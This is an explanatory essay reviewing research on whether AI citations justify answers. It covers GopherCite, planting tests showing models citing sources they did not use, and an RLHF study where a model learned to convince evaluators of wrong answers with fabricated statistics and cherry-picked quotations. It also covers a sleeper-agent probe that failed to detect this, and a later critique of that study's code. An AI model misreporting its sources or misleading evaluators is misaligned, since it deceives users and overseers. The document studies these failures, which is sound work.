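The philosopher Keith Lehrer tested this requirement with a story about a superstitious lawyer. The evidence shows that the lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everybody assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, in which the lawyer has absolute faith, indicate it. The lawyer then rechecks the evidence and finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. The lawyer sees that the argument works, but the wish to have caught the killer of all eight victims is so strong that only the cards can sustain the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman disagreed, because a belief held solely because of the cards does not seem justified.

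The dispute is about what it means to base a belief on a reason. According to causal theories, the reason has to produce or sustain the belief in the right way. According to doxastic theories, the person only has to believe that the reason is a good one. If a model can have beliefs, the same dispute applies to a model that answers from memory and then finds a passage.

A defender of checkable quotations does not have to settle whether the lawyer's belief is justified. Suppose the lawyer presents the argument in court, and a juror follows it and believes the client is innocent because of it. The juror's belief is justified whether or not the lawyer's is. Someone who reads the passage quoted under GopherCite's answer, and believes the answer because of the passage, is in the juror's position. This seems to be the best philosophical case for the view. The requirement to believe for good reasons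 applies to the reader, who can meet it without knowing anything about the model's reasons.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from training sources that influenced it. Someone checking a machine-written legal document against local law needs supporting sources, whether or not they were in the training data, while someone who wants to know which documents the model borrowed from needs the training sources that influenced it. Supporting sources do little to explain why a model produced a wrong answer, so they give its developer little help in correcting it.

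### When selection matters

The juror in this story is safe because the lawyer's argument is complete, which an ordinary legal brief is not. Suppose a defence brief quotes a ticket showing that the accused took a train out of town at noon, and a hotel record showing that he checked in elsewhere at two, but leaves out a photograph of him back in town at five, an hour before the crime. The jury can verify both documents and still reach the wrong verdict. The risk depends on how the advocate chose what to show, regardless of whether the advocate came to believe in the client because of the evidence, the cards or the fee.

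Yudkowsky uses the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, to make the same point with numbers. One of three rooms contains $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant can see that the room is empty, so the evidence is perfectly checkable. Its value still depends on the rule that the host follows:

| The host's rule | Chance that the money is behind door 3 |
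|---|---|
| Always open an empty room that the contestant did not pick | 2/3 |
| Always open door 2, whatever is behind it | 1/2 |
| Open a door only if the contestant has picked the money | 0 |

Whether a checkable quotation justifies an answer therefore depends on how the model chose the quotation, not on where the answer came from. Courts address selective evidence, as Yudkowsky notes, by having two opposed sides, so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence, whereas GopherCite's raters saw evidence from only one side.

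### Supported but false

Results on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, show how much ratings based on a quotation can differ from ratings of truth. Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quotation and decided as usual whether it was plausible and supported. In the second, raters saw the answer without its quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers. They judged whether it was literally true about the real world and whether it was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. The researchers also tested plain Gopher, which answered without quotations. The figures are percentages of answers.

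| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gopher, prompted | – | 21.2 | 31.0 | 82.2 |
| GopherCite, supervised model, best of 16 | 59.3 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 96.9 |

Even if every truthful answer was among the 59.3% that earned both marks, 36.9% of all answers earned both marks but were untrue, so at least six in ten of the answers that passed the check of the quotation were false. GopherCite was also no better than plain Gopher at giving answers that were both truthful and informative. It scored lower on truthfulness alone almost entirely because it answered more often. About 10% of plain Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with almost none of GopherCite's.

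GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings", a mistake that a rater could catch from the quotation alone. The passage supports a claim about the company's slogan, not about what happens to people who drink Red Bull, so a rater who checked the answer against the exact words of the passage would not have marked it *supported*.

Another question was what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. GopherCite answered "burn them", and quoted a sentence saying that Guy Montag is a fireman whose job is to burn outlawed books along with the houses that hide them. Read on its own, the sentence supports the answer fairly well. The only clue that it describes a novel was the page title, *Fahrenheit 451*, which would help only someone who recognised Ray Bradbury's book.

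Raters gave both answers both marks. Their comments suggest they could see the claims were not true, and Menick and colleagues concluded that the instructions and training examples had not prepared raters for metaphor, satire and fiction. Better instructions would probably have fixed part of this problem. Raters did reject an answer taken from a joke page about palm reading, which told the reader "you are a heartless pig".

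Menick and colleagues also saw a deeper problem in the format itself. A system that must quote a source can give a true answer only if some document states it. If no document does, as with the fact that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, raters have an incentive to stretch the meaning of "supported", which creates an incentive for the system to offer answers that benefit from the stretch. The format works when someone has written the correction. For example, when asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that people use only 10%.

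The diagnosis fits the firemen example better than the Red Bull one. Red Bull gives you caffeine, so a true answer about it need not be a denial, and many pages could be quoted to support that answer. It is much harder to imagine a page about how real firefighters treat houses with controversial books in them.

Google had the same problem in 2024, when its AI-written search summaries gave an absurd answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?". According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a post published that May, almost no serious page addressed the question, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article that did. The summary "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites on the subject. Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical questions and limiting the use of satire. These fixes changed which questions got a summary and which pages a summary could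 use.

### What a closer check would fix

A stricter check of the quotation can reject an answer that its passage doesn't support, but it can't supply missing evidence. If raters had read the Red Bull passage strictly, they would have rejected "wings", but they would also have rejected the true denial, because it has no passage to support it. The system would then have had good reason to say "I don't know", which is better than a false answer but still doesn't give the reader the true one.

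The same is true of several other limitations that Menick and colleagues list. GopherCite gives a single quotation, but some claims need several pieces of evidence, or an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A careful rater will notice the missing step and withhold the mark, even if the claim is true. To get the mark, the system would have to be able to show the rest of the argument.

Some true claims cannot be supported by a short quotation. To support the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, one would have to list the occupations of every president. Menick and colleagues suggest that such a claim could stand if an opponent looked for a counterexample and found none. They do not think this works for a statistical claim such as "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". The model and the opponent could each quote fifty articles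 that favour their side without settling the claim. The counts would be evidence if the articles came from a random sample, but a reader cannot tell from the quotations whether they did.

Unreliable sources are a separate problem. A passage can state the answer plainly and still be wrong, and reading it more closely will only confirm that it supports the answer, so the rater needs help judging the source. Restricting the system to approved sources would not solve this. Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and that no approved list would cover every subject people ask about.

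Contentious claims are harder still. A system can present one side of an unsettled question, or the majority's opinion, as fact and quote a source that does say so. A rater who knows about the disagreement can object, but the quotation might not reveal it. Menick and colleagues add that taking the majority verdict of several raters, a standard way to improve data, can make this worse by erasing the disagreement among them. They thought that an opposing model could help by pointing out that a claim is disputed, but that a proper solution would need research into both the social and technical sides of the problem.

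### What the checker has to notice

All this leaves the view in good shape for many ordinary questions. If a reliable page gives the years in which Lake Placid hosted the Games, hardly anything else on the web could change the answer, and it does not matter much what the model passed over. Writing q for the quotation and d for the relevant text that the model left out, a reader can safely rely on the quotation when

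P(answer is true | q, d) ≈ P(answer is true | q)

The two sides are equal for a valid proof, because the proof already makes the conclusion certain, but they may differ greatly for a disputed medical or political claim.

The reader sees q but not d, so the view holds only if the reader can notice when something important is missing. Unlike a missing step in a proof, a missing document usually leaves no visible gap. Research on overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their judges aims, in the words of the UK AISI, to turn harder problems into "easier ones where human judgment can be relied upon". Quote-citing training replaces the question "Is this answer true?" with the easier question "Does this passage convince me that it is?", which helps only if the two questions have the same answer. The famous title on the screen could have warned raters who saw the sentence about Guy Montag.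 If the sentence had come from an obscure novel with a title like a textbook's, even a careful rater would have had no reason to object.

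## The argument that a citation must name the source the model used

Readers who cannot see what a model passed over might at least want to know that the answer came from the passage on the screen. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, argue that a good citation has to tell them this. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the general name for systems that, like GopherCite, fetch documents before they answer. In such a system, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

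- the document was among those the system gave the model,
- the document supports the claim, and
- the document causally affected the claim.

Most earlier evaluations tested only citation correctness, which is whether the cited document supports the claim. A correct citation is still unfaithful if the model did not use the document to produce the claim.

A claim is more than the words next to the citation mark. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about the biggest penguin has a citation on the single word "tallest". A document can support the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, but not the adjective alone. The preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), applied the conditions to the words themselves, and the published version corrected this.

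Suppose a model has two documents in view, one stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. Somebody asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Document the model cites | How it reached "Berlin" | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|
| The one about the capital | Read it in that document | Faithful |
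| The one about the capital | Remembered it, then found a document that agreed | Correct but post-rationalised |
| The one about nightlife | Remembered it, then found a document containing the word | Wrong and post-rationalised |

A careful reader can catch the citation of the nightlife page. The other two cases look identical, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing the answer with the document.

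A faithful citation must be both "corroborative" (supporting the output) and "contributive" (influencing it), in the terms of Worledge and colleagues, although the influence here comes from a document in the model's input, not from its training data. A system that searches for evidence only after writing its answer cannot meet this standard. GopherCite could meet it because it was given documents before it answered, but its design did not guarantee that it would.

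### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The idea comes from research on explaining the decisions of language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished "plausible" explanations, which convince people, from "faithful" ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. (Their "plausible" is closer to GopherCite's *supported* mark than to its *plausible* mark.) One of their examples is a system in which a separate component writes the explanations after being trained on explanations that people wrote. The component learns to produce the kind of text a person would give as a reason, but nothing ensures that the text reflects what the model did.

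Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. A judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believe that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

They also argued that people cannot measure faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply labelled examples for a model to learn from. When a model is trained to quote its sources, raters can therefore reward faithfulness only by accident.

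An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones go with correct outputs, but they would learn nothing about the model's reasoning. The example shows why researchers shouldn't infer faithfulness from usefulness. It also supports the view that citations need not be faithful, since readers can benefit from an unfaithful explanation. Anyone who insists on faithful citations therefore has to explain what the reader loses without them.

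### What the reader loses

The main argument is that citing a reliable source does not make an answer from parametric memory reliable. Wallat and colleagues want users to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its source, which makes sense only if the answer came from that source.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a medical reference is right 99% of the time and a model's memory of the same kind of fact is right 80% of the time. An answer the model copies from the reference is then right 99% of the time, but one it recalls from memory is right only 80% of the time, even if it cites the reference because it mentions the same drug. A reader who trusts the citation without opening it will assume 99% in both cases.

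The argument is much weaker when the reference states the answer. If the model and the reference make their errors independently, both are right 79.2% of the time and both are wrong 0.2% of the time. Even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right about 99.7% of the time. If the model learned the fact from that same reference, their agreement adds little, and the figure stays near 99%. A reader who finds the answer in the reference therefore loses almost nothing if the citation is post-rationalised.

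Whether a citation names the source the model used matters more to readers who don't check the source, or can't. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and it may take an expert to decide whether one supports an answer. They also cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet established the same effect for citations.

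Where an answer comes from also determines what happens when the source changes. If the medical reference lowers a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, a model that reads the page will give the new dose, but one that answers from memory will keep giving the old dose and may still cite the page. Similarly, someone who finds an error in a source can trace the answers that depended on it only if citations name the sources the model used.

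Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or list "model memory" as its source. Omitting the citation would leave the reader without a passage to check, which is a real loss if the passage supports the answer. A system could instead label the answer as remembered and still show a passage that agrees with it, but it would first need a reliable way to tell which answers the model had remembered.

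### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues drew two testable consequences from their definition of a faithful citation. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer or the way the model arrives at it, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. They tested only the second, because they thought testing the first would require a better understanding of what happens inside the model.

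Their subject was Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. They gave it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The test has four steps:

1. Ask a question and collect the answer with its citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
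2. Copy the cited words onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this case, the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. Ask the question again with the doctored passage among the documents.
4. See whether the model now cites the doctored passage for the same words. Command R+ cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

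| Passage that received the words | Tests | Original words reappeared in the answer | Model cited the doctored passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The preprint and the published version give the same three rates. The rates count only the cases in which the original words reappeared, because the other cases have no citation to compare. As shares of all tests, they would be about 9%, 39% and 35%.

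The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted passage without dropping the real source, as it did for Carl Weathers.

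The Nixon passage does not say who played Apollo Creed, so citing it is wrong, as citing the nightlife page was. The test therefore doesn't directly detect citations that are correct but post-rationalised. It does show that a model can cite a passage just because it contains matching words, and a model that does this could produce post-rationalised citations, whether correct or incorrect. The test doesn't show whether "Carl Weathers" came from memory or from passages 1 and 2.

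### What happens without planting

Some of these citations might have appeared even if nobody had planted anything. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this. They used a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. They instructed it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

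When each sentence can have only one citation, a model that cites the doctored passage can't also cite the original source. For example, Qwen answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger that says so. Khan and Bhuyan then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave practically the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

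They always planted the four consecutive words of the sentence with the most letters. To score a test, they found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original one and checked whether it cited the doctored passage. They then subtracted the rate without planting:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control works differently for each kind of passage.

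For a relevant passage that the model did not cite, the control rate is zero by construction. Planting only adds words to the passage, so removing them restores the original input exactly. Khan and Bhuyan had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so the same input always produces the same answer. That answer does not cite the passage for this sentence, because the selection rule requires an uncited passage.

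For a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the control rate (the citation rate without planting) depends on what counts as a citation. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose the passage from those cited in the original answer. After planting, the model cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. These rates are below the control, so they do not by themselves show post-rationalisation. If only a citation on the matching sentence counts, the control rate is almost zero, and planting raises it by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the original words, so the 100% control does not undermine their 55%.

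Testing with a random passage requires a real experiment, because the researchers replace one of the five passages as well as planting words. When no words were planted, the four models in Khan and Bhuyan's study cited the random passage in 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

In Khan and Bhuyan's main results, which are for relevant, uncited passages, planting moved Qwen's citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and its answers are longer. They could not tell which of these differences explains RAGTruth's low rate.

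Qwen's 14% is far below Command R+'s 57% for the same kind of passage on questions from the same collection, but this doesn't show that Qwen more reliably cites the sources it used. Command R+ could add a citation where Qwen had to replace one, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every test, including those in which the planted words did not reappear. Qwen's rate is better evidence that matching words can outweigh support when a model chooses a citation, because Qwen replaced a better source.

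### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents had learned to search and reason over several turns through reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching a reference answer. R-Search also earned rewards for intermediate steps. None of these rewards depended on whether a citation named the passage the agent had used.

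If a model is trained to quote its sources but rewarded only for its answer, the reward doesn't directly push it towards any particular passage. The quotation term is the part of the gradient that changes the choice of passage. When the reward for answer a and passage q depends only on the answer, R(a, q) becomes R(a) and comes out of the sum over passages, which leaves R(a) × Σ_q ∇P(q | a) for each answer. The probabilities of all the passages always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the term vanishes. Training on answers could still change citations as a side effect, because the answer and the citation share the same parameters.

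The experiment measured that side effect. The table gives Qwen's rate on relevant, uncited passages and each agent's difference from it in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number would mean the agent's citations moved less often than Qwen's.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4 to 17.8) | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
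| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2 to 12.0) | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8 to 18.2) | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8 to 3.9) | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | **+3.0 (1.2 to 4.8)** |

No agent detectably improved. R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, the only difference that remained statistically significant after Khan and Bhuyan corrected for testing three agents. The difference was not significant when they planted words in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so it may be small or specific to the test.

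The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, a drop that large would roughly halve the rate. On RAGTruth, the rate could not fall by 7 points because it started at 2.9%. The results therefore count against a large improvement but not a modest one. On HAGRID, for example, the interval for ReSearch includes a reduction of a third.

Khan and Bhuyan also had to give the agents five fixed passages and a single turn to answer, although the agents had learned to choose their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same material without reinforcement learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

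The more important limitation for the dispute about GopherCite is that training did not reward these agents for convincing quotations. The study suggests that an ordinary instruction-following model already post-rationalises, and that training for accuracy alone leaves post-rationalisation at about the same level. Rewarding the citations themselves could have a different effect.

### Could the model just be following instructions?

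Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the doctored passage in their test might be following the prompt rather than post-rationalising. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages and cite them, and after planting, the doctored passage contains some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each explanation applies.

The objection is more convincing if the planted words nearly state the claim. "Heath Ledger plays the" arguably does so at the end of a passage about Batman and the Joker, but "Carl Weathers" after a speech by Nixon does not.

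Wallat and colleagues tested whether their doctored passages could support the answers. They took the cases in which Command R+ had cited a doctored passage and asked the question again, giving the model only that passage. The model reproduced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases. When given only one of the passages it had originally cited, it did so in about 30% to 37%. They concluded that most of the doctored passages did not contain the claim. That seems right, but the rate was only about twice as high with a genuine source, so the check is not very sensitive.

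The objection is also stronger against the Command R+ results than against the Qwen results. A model that can cite several passages might list its real source and then every other passage that mentions the name. That would be sloppy, but the list would still include the real source. Qwen could cite only one passage, so it was following the instruction badly when it chose a passage with four matching words over one that stated the whole claim.

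Planting text also changes the model's input, so the doctored passage might have some causal effect on the second answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the inserted text does not change where the model gets its answer. Checking this assumption requires examining the model's internals. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) did this for one model with 8 billion parameters and found that its decision to cite relied heavily on matching names between the question and the document.

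### When the model both knows and reads the answer

A deeper objection to the causal condition is that a model may use a source even if it would give the same answer without it. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and is also given a document that states it. The model would still answer "Berlin" if somebody deleted the document, but it may have taken the answer from the document when it was there. Similarly, someone who knows a friend's phone number by heart may still read it off a card, and would dial the same number without the card.

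Deleting a document has less effect when a model remembers the document's contents. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six frontier systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied various open research questions. The systems often hedged, such as by describing an open question as partly studied. Zyskind then replaced the most closely related paper in their input with one that shared only the topic. Hedging fell by 47 points when the system did not remember the missing paper, but by only 14 points when it did. Some answers named the missing paper, and 81% of those hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

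Changing what the document says, instead of deleting it, avoids the problem. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model is following the passages if it gives the false number and relying on memory if it gives the original. Given the altered passages, one model wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967. Another answer kept the true date for the start of the Seljuk Empire, 1037, but cited passages that now said 1866.

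Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that Abbas and colleagues could classify came from memory. The four largest models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these answers. The same thing would happen with the medical reference if the recommended dose changed and the model kept giving the old dose while citing the page.

These rates are lower than Command R+'s largely because the experiments measure different things. The planting test measures how often a model cites a passage that doesn't warrant it, while the replacement test measures how often the answer didn't come from the passages. Replacement is also easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original dates in the passages' titles, where a model could still read them, and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

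They also found that automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees. But in this experiment the passages no longer agreed with the remembered answers, so a good check should have caught the mismatch. The failure is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the checks than of post-rationalisation. In ordinary use, memory and passage often agree, and then even a perfect check of support could not show where the answer came from.

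The most useful result for the objection comes from 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without seeing any passages. Deleting the passages would suggest that the model did not need them. When the passages contained a false number, however, the model followed them in 191 cases. Replacing the number shows whether the answer follows the passage, which deletion can't show when the model can answer without it. The argument about reliability depends on whether the answer changes with the source, because otherwise the source's corrections and mistakes don't reach the reader. The causal condition is therefore easier to defend as a requirement that the answer would have changed if the passage had said something else.

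This version still doesn't settle where an answer came from when memory and passage agree, because a model might rely on memory except when the two conflict. The result also depends on how believable the replacement is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the false number but also included the remembered one and an objection that the source looked wrong, so both memory and passage clearly shaped those answers.

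Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict, yes-or-no faithfulness to be almost unattainable, calling it a "unicorn", and asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. For citations, one such measure would be how often an answer changes when the passage it cites is altered. Qwen2.5-7B's answers followed the altered passages about 87% of the time for facts it had already learned and about 97% for facts it had not.

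## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Rewarding a model for convincing quotations gives it an incentive to rationalise, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly models respond to it. If training on approval mainly makes answers more accurate, there is little harm in a model also getting better at choosing quotations, but if it mainly makes answers more persuasive, people will accept more of the wrong ones.

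The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be correct, is a better measure of whether training makes wrong answers more convincing than approval ratings alone. GopherCite earned higher ratings after reinforcement learning, but the increase could reflect better answers, better quotations for the same answers, or both. To measure the false positive rate before and after training, researchers need questions with known answers and judges who don't know those answers.

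### A reading test with known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is another name for training on human preferences. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages averaging around 5,000 tokens. For each question, three to five people working without a time limit had settled which answer was right. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

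The researchers used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They briefly fine-tuned it on example arguments with supervised learning, then trained it separately with two reward models, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The task-specific reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of question. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one.

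Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, then judged the model's output on a sample of 250 questions. The researchers had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, especially any who agreed with whatever the model said. Evaluators saw the question, the passage, both options and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an argument came from before or after reinforcement learning.

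| Reward model | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in either case. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not stopped trying. A few gullible people did not cause the result either, since 71% of evaluators made more mistakes after training with the task-specific reward model and 76% did with the general one.

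The false positive rates cover only the roughly 100 of the 250 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument had changed.

The figures also show roughly where the extra approval went. Let W be the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, R the share that are right and accepted, and C the share that are right. Approval is W + R, and the error rate is W + (C − R). If C stays the same, then

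change in W = (change in approval + change in error) / 2

change in R = (change in approval − change in error) / 2

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100, and about 5 fewer right ones. With the general reward model, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one.

In a parallel test on programming problems, training raised approval by 14.3 points but barely improved correctness, and the false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

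### What the evaluators found convincing

The model invented evidence before and after reinforcement learning, but was better at it afterwards. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Before training, the model chose the wrong answer and gave a loose argument about publishers saving money. Afterwards it chose the same answer and presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers, dates and sums in the billions. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

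Another example is closer to GopherCite. The question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose aliens both before and after training. Before training, it quoted a remark about everybody being happy, and an evaluator pointed out that this did nothing to show that the Belphins weren't robots. After training, it quoted a speech about coming from "beyond the stars", and an evaluator wrote that the argument "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". Wen and colleagues class this as cherry-picking from the passage. Checking that the quoted words appear in the source would not have exposed the mistake.

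The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily spotted. After training, it usually stuck to its answer, and its logical errors were harder to see.

### The control and the probe

To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the model again with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Evaluators judged its answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the reward models. The arguments were mostly unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, as one would expect when the reward does not depend on the argument.

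Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had built the probe to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded the model's activity on two short texts, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful, and used the difference between the two recordings to score new outputs. On sleeper agents, the probe had a 99.3% chance of ranking a random bad output above a random good one. On the model trained with human feedback, it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, even after Wen and colleagues modified it to improve its performance.

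The probe may have failed because a model that defends whatever answer it has given is in much the same internal state whether the answer is right or wrong. A sleeper agent, by contrast, behaves differently when it sees its trigger, so there is a difference for a probe to find. The result rules out relying on this probe, but other methods of reading a model's internals might still work.

### Bugs in the training setup

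Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

The model being trained did not receive most of each story, because the code cut the text off after about 480 tokens, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the right answer. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories did not. This is a model's estimate, but GPT-4o answered 95% of the same questions correctly from the full text.

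During reinforcement learning, both reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the model's response, without the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the story. Neither could therefore check whether a quotation was genuine or compare an answer with the text.

The critics noticed a problem when their own trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before training, the original model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time, so training hardly changes its accuracy and can improve only the argument that follows the answer.

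The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. Chandna and colleagues said they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result.

### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. Then they made three changes:

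1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts.
2. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model.
3. They rewrote the prompts. The model now had to reason before giving its answer, and the reward model was told which quotations matched the story exactly and not to trust the others.

When the model and the reward model could both see the evidence, training on the reward model's approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%.

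A further run kept the new model and the new prompts but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story produced most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This is evidence against the critics' statement that the missing text was "entirely" responsible for the original pattern, because the pattern disappeared even though the text was still missing. The critics did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

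They count the reward model as exploited only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. The run without the full story doesn't meet that definition, because the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance. But the result is quite close to what Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators, whose approval rose while correctness barely changed.

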